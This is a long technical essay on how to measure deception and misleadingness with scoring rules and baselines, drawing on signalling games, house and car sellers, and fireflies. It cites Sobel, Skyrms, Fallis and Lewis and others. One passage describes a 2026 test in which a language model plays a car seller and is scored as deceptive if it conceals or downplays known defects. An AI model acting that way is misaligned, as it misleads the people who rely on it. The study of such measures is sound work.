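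Suppose a seller has to send a buyer one of two brochures for a house on a noisy street. One shows the garden, the other shows the kitchen, and neither has a noise rating. The buyer starts with a 0.5 probability that the street is noisy, and she wrongly believes that brochures for noisy streets carry a noise rating. If either brochure would lower her probability to 0.4, the seller's choice makes no difference, but measured from her prior he misleads her whichever he sends. If the garden brochure would lower it to 0.3 instead, he still can't avoid misleading her, but by Sobel's definition only sending the garden brochure is deceptive, because the kitchen brochure would have left her closer to the truth.

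Neither problem arises if the observer knows the agent's policy, because her posteriors then average to her prior. Both problems matter for observers with mistaken models, who are also the easiest to mislead. The best-available baseline avoids both, but its score is never negative, so it can't distinguish an agent that helped as much as it could from one that had no influence.

A truthful policy usually sets a stricter standard than the prior. If the observer knows the honest policy, the result of Francetich and Kreps implies that a message sent under it does not worsen her expected log score in any state. An agent can therefore leave her better informed than she was before the message, but worse informed than an honest agent would have.

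### Withholding part of the truth

The main dispute about baselines concerns the elimination row. The amphibious female who says "terrestrial or amphibious" improves the male's belief but leaves him 0.693 nats short of the truth. She benefits from this because she earns 10 when he acts on the shared signal and would earn only 2 if he knew her type.

Fallis and Lewis hold that she has not deceived him, because he ends up closer to the truth than he was before. They follow philosophers who call this "keeping someone in the dark", and they quote Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth".

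Sobel's definition, by contrast, counts the sender's signal as deceptive if she could have disclosed her type in full. This kind of deception can even be the only equilibrium outcome in a disclosure game, where the sender can withhold information but cannot make false claims. That can happen, for instance, when the receiver isn't sure the sender has any information to disclose. Sobel also points out that the US Federal Trade Commission explicitly recognizes in its guidelines that omitting information may be deceptive.

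The two positions can agree when an observer expects disclosure, because she will then draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a car has a gearbox fault, and the buyer initially gives this a probability of 5%. If she expects sellers to mention such faults nine times in ten, this seller's silence lowers her probability to about 0.5%. That is a fall of 2.26 nats even when measured from her prior, so Fallis and Lewis, who accept that withholding information sometimes misleads, could agree that he has misled her. If she expects every seller to keep quiet about faults, silence leaves her at 5%. The score is then zero when measured from her prior, but 3.00 nats when measured from the belief that full disclosure would have produced.

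Only the second kind of silence is in dispute. Whether the seller has done anything wrong in that case depends on whether he owed her the information, which no formula for comparing beliefs can settle. Where such a duty exists, full disclosure is the natural baseline. *The Point of No Return* (2026) builds this duty into a test of language models, in which a model plays a car seller who knows the defects and answers a buyer's questions. The test counts the model as deceptive if it conceals or downplays a known issue. For a stranger who owes the observer nothing, the observer's prior belief seems a fairer baseline.

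### What counts as a truthful policy

The weakest standard is that an honest agent says nothing false. Sobel calls a message true if it names a set of states that includes the actual one, and calls it the whole truth if it names that state alone. When S2 is the true state, an honest agent could say "S2", "S1 or S2", "S2 or S3", or "S1, S2 or S3". A credulous observer who starts with equal probabilities would then assign S2 a probability of 1, 1/2, 1/2 or 1/3 respectively. Misdirection scores from 1.504 against the first of these baselines down to 0.405 against the last. Literal truth doesn't determine a baseline, so whoever chooses among the honest policies can pick one that gives the score they want.

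Whether messages are literally true also has little effect on the beliefs of an observer who knows the agent's policy. Sobel shows that, when messages don't directly affect payoffs, the messages in any informative equilibrium can be relabelled so that every type of sender lies, without changing what the receiver believes or does. If senders don't randomise, the messages can also be relabelled so that every type tells the truth. If senders do randomise, telling the truth requires a language that can express probabilities. The misdirection signal could then mean "seven in nine females who send this are terrestrial", which is true, and the male would still assign a probability of 2/9 to her actual type.

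People who want to mislead often prefer to do so without saying anything false. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, senders with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lying, particularly when they could evade by telling part of the truth. If an honest policy were defined only as one that makes no false statements, much of this behaviour would count as honest.

Full disclosure is stricter and leaves less to choose, but it isn't always possible. The females with only two signals can't reveal three types, and a house seller can't describe everything about a house. In some settings, researchers can instead observe what people do after a transparent presentation. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) let sellers censor the odds of a lottery, add a highly selective sample of its results, or both. Buyers were willing to pay twice as much for lotteries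 with both features as for those presented transparently, and censoring the odds had the larger effect. These are prices rather than probabilities, but researchers could ask buyers for their beliefs in the same way and get a truthful-policy posterior without modeling anyone's inferences.

A third standard requires the honest policy to be as informative as the actual one, measured by the mutual information between state and message. The central example doesn't meet this standard, because the randomising policy behind misdirection and extra help carries 0.745 nats on average, while the honest policy of saying "terrestrial or amphibious" carries 0.637. Under an equally informative honest policy, terrestrial and amphibious females would reveal their exact type about 24% of the time and otherwise say "terrestrial or amphibious". This policy's log score in the true state, averaged over those two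 messages, is −0.530. Against this baseline, misdirection scores 0.974 and extra help scores −0.278. An amphibious female sends the misdirection signal two times in nine and the extra help signal seven times in nine, so her average score is exactly zero.

The average over all states and messages is zero because an observer who understands both policies gains the same amount from each on average. If she misunderstands the actual policy, the average is the loss caused by her mistake, such as the trusting house buyer's loss of 0.235 nats per house. Equal informativeness is therefore a good standard for testing whether an agent exploits misplaced trust, but it does not penalize an agent who tells everyone very little.

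This standard is also the fairest for agents who can't say much. Martínez argues that a sender and receiver who share a limited channel can cooperate perfectly and still exchange signals that Skyrms's theory classifies as deceptive. Comparing such a sender with one who has unlimited words would attribute the effects of the channel's limits to the sender.

### True remarks that mislead

The house with many bathrooms shows why a truthful policy has to specify which truths the agent tells. Suppose the buyer thinks many and few bedrooms are equally likely, and that 80% of houses with many bedrooms have many bathrooms, compared with 20% of houses with few bedrooms. The house has few bedrooms and many bathrooms. When the seller truthfully mentions the bathrooms, the buyer's probability for few bedrooms falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of 0.916 nats.

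Even a credulous observer, who takes the remark literally, arrives at the same 0.2 by dropping the houses with few bathrooms and rescaling the rest. But if the states are complete descriptions of the house, the remark has helped her. It raised her probability for the true description, few bedrooms and many bathrooms, from 0.1 to 0.2. A true statement always raises this probability for a credulous observer, because it rules out only false descriptions. It can still lower her probability for one part of the true description, as it does here for few bedrooms, the part she cares about.

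How badly the seller comes out depends on the honest seller with whom one compares him:

- An honest seller who always reports the number of bathrooms would have said the same thing, so the score on the bedroom question is 0.
- An honest seller who tosses a coin to decide which kind of room to report would have revealed the number of bedrooms half the time, so the score is 0.805.
- An honest seller who reports both would have left no doubt, so the score is 1.609.

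The first comparison is misleading if the actual seller chose his subject strategically. Suppose he mentions the bedrooms when there are many, and otherwise mentions the bathrooms if there are many of those. A buyer who knew this would conclude from the bathroom remark that the house had few bedrooms. The remark deceives only a buyer who thinks he would have mentioned the bathrooms however many bedrooms there were. The deception therefore lies in his rule for choosing what to say, and checking whether each sentence is true would not reveal it.

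### The belief that the sender's own policy warrants

McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) builds a definition of deception on the case of the rogue who exploits the trust that other senders have earned. A sender misuses a signal if an observer who knew that sender's own policy would give the true state a higher probability than the actual observer, who knows only the general practice, does. If $P_G(s \mid m)$ is the belief that sender $G$'s own policy warrants, the condition is

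$$\ln P_G(s^* \mid m) - \ln Q(s^* \mid m) > 0$$

McWhirter also requires that the actual observer give some false state too much probability, but this follows because probabilities add up to one. Misuse counts as deception only if the sender benefits.

The criterion separates two ways a seller can mislead. When the exaggerating house seller calls a noisy street quiet, the trusting buyer loses 1.61 nats. She would have lost 0.29 of these even if she had known his policy, and she loses the other 1.32 because she takes him for a typical seller. McWhirter's criterion counts only the second part.

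Fallis and Lewis reply that misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. It isn't necessary because deception can occur even if every female in the population follows the policy behind the misdirection case. No female then departs from the general practice, so none misuses a signal, but an amphibious female who sends the "terrestrial" signal still misleads the male and benefits from it.

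Fallis and Lewis use a hypothetical signal to show that misuse isn't sufficient for deception. Coming from an average sender, the signal moves the observer's probabilities for three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue sends it in the first two states and never in the third, so an observer who knew the rogue's policy would move to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the first state is true, the observer gives it 2/5 instead of 1/2, which counts as misuse. But she gave it only 1/3 before the signal, so her belief has moved toward the truth. Fallis and Lewis think it would be a stretch to call this deception, even if the rogue benefited.

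Their example works because the rogue is more informative than the average sender. A perfectly honest seller in a town of exaggerators is in the same position. When he truthfully calls a street quiet, buyers assign only 0.625 probability to its being quiet, although his own policy warrants certainty, so by this measure he misuses the word by 0.470 nats. The benefit requirement would usually exclude his case, since he gains nothing from the buyers' distrust. But the comparison of beliefs alone measures the observer's mistake about the sender, which can come from trusting him too little as well as too much.

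*$\aleph$-IPOMDP* (2024) makes a similar comparison for agents that reason about one another at different depths. It measures the victim's regret by comparing the reward she expects from her own choice with the reward she could expect if she reasoned deeply enough to see through the deceiver's policy. Calculating this regret requires knowing her payoffs as well as her beliefs.

### Divergence between behaviours

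Some research on planning applies KL divergence to agents' behaviour instead of observers' beliefs. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) models an adversary who watches a team of agents and tries to predict how they will divide themselves among several locations. The adversary expects certain paths for each possible division. The team can exaggerate by making its paths diverge more from those expected for its real plan than from those expected for a decoy plan. The difference between the two divergences is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the decoy, so it measures how much evidence the team gives the adversary for the wrong plan.

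A single divergence of this kind is easy to misread, because a small value shows only that an agent behaves as an observer would expect of the kind of agent in the comparison. For example, a spy who behaves exactly like a tourist has no divergence from tourist behaviour, which is why observers mistake the spy for a tourist.

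## Errors nearer the truth and errors that change decisions

The log score, the Brier score over states and the log-odds against all rivals treat all false states alike, so they stay the same if two false states swap probabilities. This is harmless when the states are suspects in a murder, but not when they are amounts of money. Suppose a used car is worth $10,000, and a buyer thinks it equally likely to be worth $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000. One remark by the seller would leave her with a probability of 0.2 on the true value and 0.4 on each of the values $1,000 away, while another would put the 0.4s on the values $2,000 away. Either remark leaves the log score unchanged, because the true value keeps its 0.2, and worsens the Brier score by 0.16. Yet after the first remark she has correctly ruled out the two most distant values, and after the second she puts 80% of her probability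 on them.

### Two scores that respond to distance

The ranked probability score applies the Brier score's squared gaps to a series of "at most" questions. Number the states from 1 to $n$ in order, let $t$ be the true one, and let $F(k)$ be the observer's probability that the quantity is at most the $k$-th value. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \big(F(k) - \mathbf{1}[t \le k]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t \le k]$ is 1 if the true value is at most the $k$-th and 0 otherwise.

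The earth mover's distance treats a belief as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to move it to where it belongs, counting the amount moved times the distance. Since all the probability belongs on the true state, this is simply the average distance from the truth:

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_s P(s)\,|s - t|$$

The earth mover's distance has the same formula as the ranked probability score, except that it adds up the sizes of the gaps between the buyer's cumulative probabilities and the correct answers, not their squares. After the first remark, the buyer's probabilities for "at most $8,000", "at most $9,000", "at most $10,000" and "at most $11,000" are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the correct answers are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The gaps are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Their squares add up to a ranked probability score of 0.32, and the gaps themselves add up to an earth mover's distance of 0.8 steps, or $800.

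| Belief about the car | Probability of the truth | Brier | RPS | EMD (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 0.2 on each value | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 on each value one step away | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 on each value two steps away | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 on the value one step below | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The first remark helped the buyer and the second misled her, according to both new scores. The scores differ on the last row, in which the buyer puts 0.8 on $9,000. Her average distance from the truth is the same as if she had split that 0.8 between $9,000 and $11,000, but her errors all lie on one side of the truth, and one gap of 0.8 counts for more than two gaps of 0.4 when the gaps are squared.

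The expected number of wrong facts, which belief misalignment tracks, is also an earth mover's distance, with distance measured in facts instead of dollars. It shares the weakness of not being a proper score. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, imagines someone whose evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is only one. Under the earth mover's distance, she expects an error of 1.26 planets if she reports this belief, but only 0.78 if she moves the 0.1 from "one" to "seven", a number her evidence has ruled out. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, removes this incentive, because she expects a score of 0.63 if she keeps her belief and 0.69 if she makes the move.

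### Can a proper score reward nearness?

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that proper scores cannot adequately account for nearness to the truth. The argument rests on Proximity, the principle that someone who has spread her probability over several states loses no accuracy by moving all of it to the one nearest the truth.

Suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy, and a forecaster is evenly split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each forecast is wrong about one fact, so Proximity implies that her score should not get worse if she becomes certain of "hot and dry". Suppose also that she is scored on heat and rain separately, with a penalty from 0 to 1 for each. If she is certain of "hot and dry", her penalties are 0 for heat and 1 for rain. If she is split, she gives each fact a probability of 1/2 and receives the same penalty for both. Under a proper score this penalty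 must be less than 1/2, as in Lewis and Fallis's argument about adding up penalties, so her total is less than 1. The split belief therefore scores better than the certain one, which violates Proximity. For example, if each penalty is the squared gap between her probability and the truth, the total is 0.5 for the split belief and 1 for the certain one.

Oddie shows that giving weight to compound propositions, such as "hot or rainy", doesn't help either. The comparison above rules out weight on everything except whether heat and rain go together (both or neither). A second comparison, between certainty in "hot and dry" and a belief split between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry", rules that out too. "Hot and dry" is nearer the truth, but it is wrong about whether heat and rain go together, while "cold and dry" is right, so certainty in the nearer state again gets a larger penalty than the split.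 The proof covers scores that add up penalties proposition by proposition, and Oddie leaves open whether another kind of proper score could satisfy Proximity.

Dunn replies that Proximity is false. A forecaster who gives a third of her probability to each of three wrong forecasts, and then becomes certain of one of them, commits too heavily to one falsehood, even if it is among those nearest the truth. Accuracy requires high probabilities for truths and low ones for falsehoods, and the spread-out belief keeps the probability of each falsehood low. Mărginean (2026) also gives up Proximity to defend the Brier score against Oddie, in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*.

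For measuring misleadingness, Dunn's argument is stronger. Suppose the buyer thinks the car is equally likely to be worth $9,000 or $11,000, and the seller of a similar car makes her certain that the car is worth $9,000. Her average estimate was correct at $10,000 and is now $1,000 too low. The earth mover's distance, which satisfies Proximity, stays at one step. The ranked probability score worsens from 0.5 to 1, which fits the natural view that the seller misled her.

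### Weights, and what they do to elimination

Dunn proposes adding up a proper penalty over propositions, with some propositions weighted more than others. If all the weights were equal, the total would not reflect nearness to the truth. Suppose it will be both rainy and windy. "Rainy but calm" seems nearer the truth than "dry and calm", but the two forecasts are right about the same number of the propositions one can build from rain and wind. "Dry and calm" is wrong about rain but right about other propositions that "rainy but calm" gets wrong, such as that it will be rainy if and only if it is windy. Dunn lets the weights depend on the interests of the person who holds the beliefs or of the person who scores them.

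Those interests can reverse a result. In one of Dunn's cases, the forecaster gives 0.1 to the true forecast, "rainy and windy", and 0.3 to each of the other three. She then correctly rules out "dry and calm". Her probability for rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and so does her probability for wind, so she has improved if those are the facts that count. But her probability that rain and wind go together (both occur or neither does), which is true, falls from 0.4 to 0.14, so the same correct information has misled her if that is what she wanted to know.

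Dunn uses nearness in this way against Fallis and Lewis's claim that ruling out a falsehood always makes a belief more accurate. In the counterexample about propositions A, B and C, learning that A was true made the observer lose her true beliefs in B and C. Dunn then keeps all her probabilities and changes only the facts, so that A and C are true and B is false. Learning A now corrects her about B as well, and her expected number of errors falls from 1.8 to 1.0 instead of rising. Scores over complete states can't distinguish the two situations. In both, the log score improves by the same amount and the Brier score worsens from 1.67 to 1.88, because the true state has the same probability and the false states have the same set of probabilities.

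Schoenfield also rejects Proximity, but asks what should replace it. A weaker requirement is that the belief nearer the truth should score better when everything else is equal. The ranked probability score, which is the Brier score with equal weights on all the "at most" propositions, meets this requirement when the changes lie on one side of the truth. For example, if two beliefs differ only in that one gives 0.3 to $11,000 and 0.1 to $12,000, while the other gives 0.1 to $11,000 and 0.3 to $12,000, the first scores better.

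Moving probability nearer to the truth can worsen a belief's score if the probability crosses from one side of the truth to the other. Suppose the true price is $10,000 and the buyer gives 0.91 to $8,000, 0.01 to $9,000, 0.03 to $11,000 and 0.05 to $12,000. Swapping the 0.01 and the 0.05 moves probability nearer to $10,000, and the earth mover's distance falls from 1.96 to 1.92 steps. But the ranked probability score worsens from 1.68 to 1.75, because the buyer was already far too confident that the price was below $10,000 and the swap increases that confidence. Schoenfield traces such cases to differences in how evenly beliefs spread probability over the false propositions that count. If two beliefs give the truth the same probability and are equally even, the nearer one always scores better.

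Schoenfield proved these results only for certain kinds of distance. McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, constructs a strictly proper score that rewards nearness for any finite list of states and any distance between them. The construction merges each pair of states in turn, calculates the log score on each shortened list, and adds up the results, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. Merging the truth with a falsehood gives credit for probability on that falsehood, and the nearest falsehoods get the most credit.

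With a weight of $1/(1+d)$ for states $d$ steps apart, the one-step remark about the car worsens the buyer's score by 0.06 and the two-step remark worsens it by 0.42. This ranks the remarks in the same order as the ranked probability score, but both are misleading by this score. Whether the one-step remark helped her therefore depends on how much nearness can compensate for extra confidence in a falsehood, and a preference for nearness alone doesn't settle that.

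All these scores also require someone to choose a measure of distance between answers, and the obvious choice can be wrong. Mărginean asks how many legs there are in a house where everyone is able-bodied and the true answer is 90. By subtraction, 91 is closer than 94, but 94 is arguably the better answer, since legs come in pairs. In Schoenfield's example, the right distance depends on the decision a host has to make. He expects fifteen guests. If he needs chairs, fourteen is close to fifteen, but if he is planning a game for pairs, thirteen is closer than fourteen because, like fifteen, it is odd.

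### Damage

Sobel distinguishes deception, which concerns beliefs, from damage, which concerns payoffs. A message is damaging if another message available to the agent would have led the receiver to a choice with a better payoff in the true state. The US Federal Trade Commission includes a similar condition in its definition of deception, which requires a material effect on the consumer. In Sobel's terms, deception and damage can each occur without the other. A doctor who hides a painful detail of a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient without harming them, and a misled buyer suffers no damage if she would have bought the same car anyway.

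Sobel's first result linking the two concerns a receiver who must match the state exactly. Each state has one right action with its own reward, and every other action earns nothing. If a message is deceptive in Sobel's sense, which compares the truth's odds after it with those after an alternative message, she would have done at least as well after the alternative. She chooses the state for which probability times reward is highest, and the alternative gives the truth at least as good odds against every rival it leaves possible. So if she picks the true state after the deceptive message, she would also have picked it after the alternative, leaving ties aside.

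The converse also holds: if a message isn't deceptive, there are rewards for which it serves the observer better than any other message. The misdirection case is an example when the only alternative is to leave the male's belief unchanged. Suppose the female is amphibious, and he earns 1 for correctly treating a female as terrestrial, 4 for amphibious and 5 for aquatic. With equal probabilities, he chooses "aquatic" and earns nothing. After the misdirection signal, his probabilities are 7/9, 2/9 and 0, so his expected reward is 0.78 for "terrestrial" and 0.89 for "amphibious". He chooses "amphibious" and earns 4, even though the signal lowered his probability for the truth by a third.

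Exact matching is a narrow kind of decision, and a deceptive message can help the observer in other kinds. Suppose the second state is true and she receives the message that was deceptive but not strongly so, which moves her from equal probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). She can take a bet that pays 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and loses 4 in the third. She would decline it with equal probabilities, but after the message she accepts and wins 1. Her error did no harm because accepting is the right choice in both the first state and the true one.

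Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message is damaging to the receiver whenever the two beliefs lead her to different best choices. Only strongly deceptive messages are damaging under all preferences for which those choices differ.

The first half has a short proof. In strong deception, the alternative belief is a mixture of the observer's actual belief and certainty in the truth, so the expected payoff of any action under it is the same mixture of the payoff she now expects and the payoff in the true state. Suppose the alternative belief would lead her to a different action. That action is no better than the one she chose under her actual belief, but at least as good under the alternative belief. It must therefore do at least as well in the true state, and strictly better unless there is a tie. The proof covers the confusion case if the performer could have left the observer's belief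 alone. Her confusion would then never give her a higher payoff than her original belief in any decision, whereas misdirection helps with some decisions and harms with others.

Sobel suggests looking for definitions between these extremes. If a receiver tries to get as close as possible to the true value of an ordered quantity, messages that move her belief further from that value should count as deceptive, even if they don't change the probability she assigns to it.

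### Proper scores as averages over decisions

Often nobody knows which decision the observer will face. A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish shows how to average over the possible decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the theorem with the example of a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, her payoff is −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, her payoff is −2 with it and 0 without it. A wrong decision therefore lowers her payoff by 3 if it rains and by 2 if it stays dry, so she should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5.

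Any choice between two actions that depends on one proposition has a threshold $q$ of this kind. Apart from the overall stakes, failing to act when the proposition is true costs $1-q$, and acting when it is false costs $q$. Let $m(q)$ be the weight of decisions with threshold $q$, meaning how likely the observer is to face them multiplied by how much is at stake. Her expected loss from holding probability $x$ is then

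$$\text{if true: } \int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \qquad\qquad \text{if false: } \int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

If the proposition is true, she decides wrongly when the threshold is above $x$, and if it is false, she decides wrongly when the threshold is below $x$. By Schervish's theorem, every such average is a proper score, and it is strictly proper if $m$ is positive almost everywhere. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, a suitable choice of weights generates any continuous strictly proper score for a single proposition.

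A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score for one proposition, which is $(1-x)^2$ if the proposition is true and $x^2$ if it is false. A weight of $1/(q(1-q))$ gives the log score. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 1/2 and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1.

These weights explain why the two scores disagree about small probabilities. The log score worsens more when the truth's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01 than when it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the one-proposition Brier score worsens by only 0.020 in the first case and by 0.110 in the second. The first fall matters only for decisions with thresholds between 1% and 2%, such as whether to insure against a rare disaster, and the log score gives these much more weight. Levinstein points out that even for insurance, the log score eventually gives too much weight to differences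 between very small probabilities. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire is one in a hundred will pay much more for cover than one who thinks it is one in ten thousand, but one in a million and one in ten million are practically the same.

The theorem also gives a practical reason to prefer Dunn's view to Proximity. Schoenfield considers someone who may have to bet on either of two false propositions at unknown odds. If all thresholds are equally likely, she loses $x^2/2$ on average by assigning probability $x$ to a falsehood. She therefore loses 0.16 in total if she assigns 0.4 to each falsehood, and 0.32 if she assigns 0.8 to one and 0 to the other. By the same reasoning, the ranked probability score suits a car buyer who may face any yes-or-no decision that depends on whether the value exceeds some cutoff, with all cutoffs and thresholds weighted equally. Every weighting of decisions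 gives a proper score, so none produces the earth mover's distance, which is improper.

### A single known decision

If the observer faces only one decision, and everyone knows which, all the weight falls on one threshold. Her loss then depends only on which side of it her probability lies. Suppose it is going to rain, and someone lowers the woman's probability of rain before she decides about the umbrella:

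| Probability of rain | Fall in log score | Rise in Brier score | Loss from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.45 | 0.747 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.41 to 0.39 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 3 |

The first change is far larger by either score, but she still takes her umbrella. The second is barely noticeable, but it leads her to leave the umbrella behind, and she gets wet. The loss from one known decision is still a proper score, but not strictly proper, because all beliefs on the same side of the threshold receive the same score.

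A known decision can also make distance irrelevant. Suppose the car buyer has to name a single price and loses a dollar for every dollar by which she misses the true value. Her best choice is the median of her belief, the price she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. If she puts 0.4 on each value one step away, or on each value two steps away, the median is $10,000 and she loses nothing. If she puts 0.8 on $9,000, she names $9,000 and loses $1,000. Now suppose instead that the price is fixed at a bargain $9,500, and she will walk away if she sees more than a 30% chance that the car is worth only $8,000. The belief with 0.4 on each value two steps away makes her walk away and costs her the $500 she would have gained, while the other two beliefs cost her nothing.

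## Agreement with ordinary judgements of deception

The table shows how the main measures score the four test cases. A positive number means the observer ended up worse off than with the comparison belief, except in the last two rows, which show only the size of a difference.

| Measure | Elimination | Misdirection | Extra help | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log score (nats) | −0.405 | 0.405 | −0.847 | 0.693 |
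| Rise in total on false states | −0.167 | 0.111 | −0.444 | 0.333 |
| Does any false state gain? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rise in Brier score | −0.167 | 0.543 | −0.568 | 0.500 |
| Rise in spherical score | −0.130 | 0.303 | −0.384 | 0.365 |
| Fall in log-odds against all rivals | −0.693 | 0.560 | −1.946 | 1.386 |
| Leading falsehood's gain on the truth | 0 | 0.556 | −0.556 | 0.500 |
| Sobel's test, against an unchanged belief | No | No | No | Yes |
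| Log-score loss against "S1 or S2" | 0 | 0.811 | −0.442 | 0.875 |
| Log-score loss against best available signal | 0 | 1.253 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Log-score loss against full disclosure | 0.693 | 1.504 | 0.251 | 1.099 |
| KL divergence from the belief after "S1 or S2" | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.598 |
| Deceptive regret (total change in probabilities) | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.667 |

Almost everyone would agree that the misdirection signal misleads and the extra-help signal doesn't. KL divergence and deceptive regret give the two signals the same score, so they fail to distinguish even this clearest case. Sobel's test does not count misdirection as deceptive if the sender's only alternative was to leave the belief unchanged, and the full-disclosure baseline rates even extra help as partly misleading. Only Skyrms's condition on false states and the full-disclosure baseline count elimination as misleading.

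The measures also differ on whether misdirection or confusion is worse. The Brier score, the leading falsehood's gain and the two strictest baselines rate misdirection as worse, which fits Mahon's view that a confused observer is merely ignorant. The log score, the spherical score and the log-odds rate confusion as worse.

All these disagreements are about how to score a change in belief. Others arise because people's judgements depend on something besides that change.

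### Prey that expect the trick

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms, whom Fallis and Lewis quote, treats this as obvious deception: "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?" Yet once the prey expect the trick, the false signal raises the probability they assign to the truth, as it did for the fictional fireflies in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*.

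The change happens gradually. In that essay's example, the prey start with probabilities of 1/3 for a mate, 1/6 for a predator and 1/2 for nothing. Suppose that mates always flash, and that the prey always know what share $f$ of predators imitate them. After a flash, the probability of a predator is $f/(2+f)$. If a predator sent the flash, the scores are:

| Share of predators that imitate | Probability of "predator" after a flash | Fall in log score | Fall in log-odds against "mate" |
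|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.048 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 4 in 10 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.92 |
| All | 0.333 | −0.69 | 0 |

The predator behaves the same way in every row. By the log score, its flash misleads the prey only when fewer than four in ten predators imitate it, and helps them when more do. By the log-odds against "mate", the flash never helps the prey, but the drop it causes shrinks to zero when every predator imitates it.

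Fallis and Lewis agree that the signal seems deceptive in this case, but they accept that it is not. They consider two ways to avoid that conclusion. One is to say that a signal can mislead without making beliefs less accurate, but then turning over an empty cup in the shell game might mislead too. The other is to count keeping someone in the dark as deception, which they reject here, as they do in the elimination case.

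The essay is less willing to conclude that the predator does not deceive, and compares that conclusion to an executive's defence that a lie may not really be a lie if everyone knows about it. It prefers an idea from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Mates and their suitors both benefit if the flash means "a mate is here", so a predator that sends it sends something false, however well the prey discount it. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that the predator deceives, but it relies on what the signal means rather than on what the prey believe.

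One commenter on the essay considers the prey's decision instead. Suppose the value of approaching is 3 if there is a mate, −3 if there is a predator and −2 if there is nothing. Before the flash, the expected value of approaching is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the firefly stays away. After the flash it is 2 − 1 = 1, so the firefly approaches the predator and loses 3. Its beliefs are more accurate by the log score, but they lead it to a worse choice. In Sobel's terms, the flash does damage, provided the predator could have stayed dark.

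A belief score can also agree with the ordinary judgement if it uses a different list of states. If the only states are "mate" and "no mate", the truth is "no mate", and its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3, a loss of 0.693 nats. Another commenter argues that the imitators keep adding noise even after the prey have adapted. That is right for the two-state list, where full imitation halves the average information in the signal, from 0.637 to 0.318 nats. But with all three states on the list, the average information rises slightly, to 0.693 nats, because the signal now also carries information about predators. The two-state list seems the better choice for scoring the predator's flash, because the prey is trying to find out whether a mate is there.

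### Mistakes and kindness

A traveller thinks the last train is equally likely to leave at ten or at eleven. It leaves at ten, but someone tells her eleven, and her probability for the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The speaker might be a hotel keeper who wants her to miss the train, a stranger who misread the timetable, or a friend who is keeping her in town for her own surprise party. Most people would say that the hotel keeper deceived her, the stranger didn't, and the friend did, but kindly. The prior, the posterior and the true state are the same in all three cases, so any score calculated only from them must be the same too. For example, the log of her probability for the truth falls by 1.609 nats in each case.

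The speakers differ in why they said it. The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to mislead, which excludes the stranger. One commenter on the firefly essay notes that this intention requires a model of the victim's beliefs, which a firefly presumably lacks. Biologists therefore usually ask whether the sender benefits. Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can serve the same purpose as intention. If the sender benefits from misleading the receiver, something such as natural selection keeps the signal in use, so the receiver is not misled by accident.

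Whether the sender benefits also depends on the baseline. Skyrms compares what she earns with what she would earn if the receiver knew the truth. In the two-state game, a possibly mistaken sender's signal lowers the receiver's probability for the truth from 1/2 to 1/3. The signal earns her 4, and she would earn nothing if the receiver knew the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's baseline. Yet her signals in that state earn 4.5 on average, so selection would make this one rarer. Her whole strategy earns 8.3 on average, compared with 6 for always revealing the truth and 12 for revealing nothing. Adopting it would be an improvement if she used to reveal the truth, but would seem a mistake if she used to reveal nothing.

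The opposite can also happen. When females have only two signals, an amphibious female who poses as terrestrial earns 5 instead of 2, so selection favours the pose. But she would earn 10 if the male knew her type, so by Skyrms's comparison she doesn't benefit. Fallis and Lewis count her as deceptive.

Skyrms's formal definition also requires that the deception leave the receiver worse off, though he doubts that much depends on this. Fallis and Lewis drop the condition because it would exclude white lies, and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why anyone sends the signal. They count benefits to a sender's relatives as benefits to the sender, but they admit that some people deceive on purpose and gain nothing. It makes sense to accept either benefit or intention as sufficient, since requiring benefit would exclude these people and requiring intention would exclude the fireflies.

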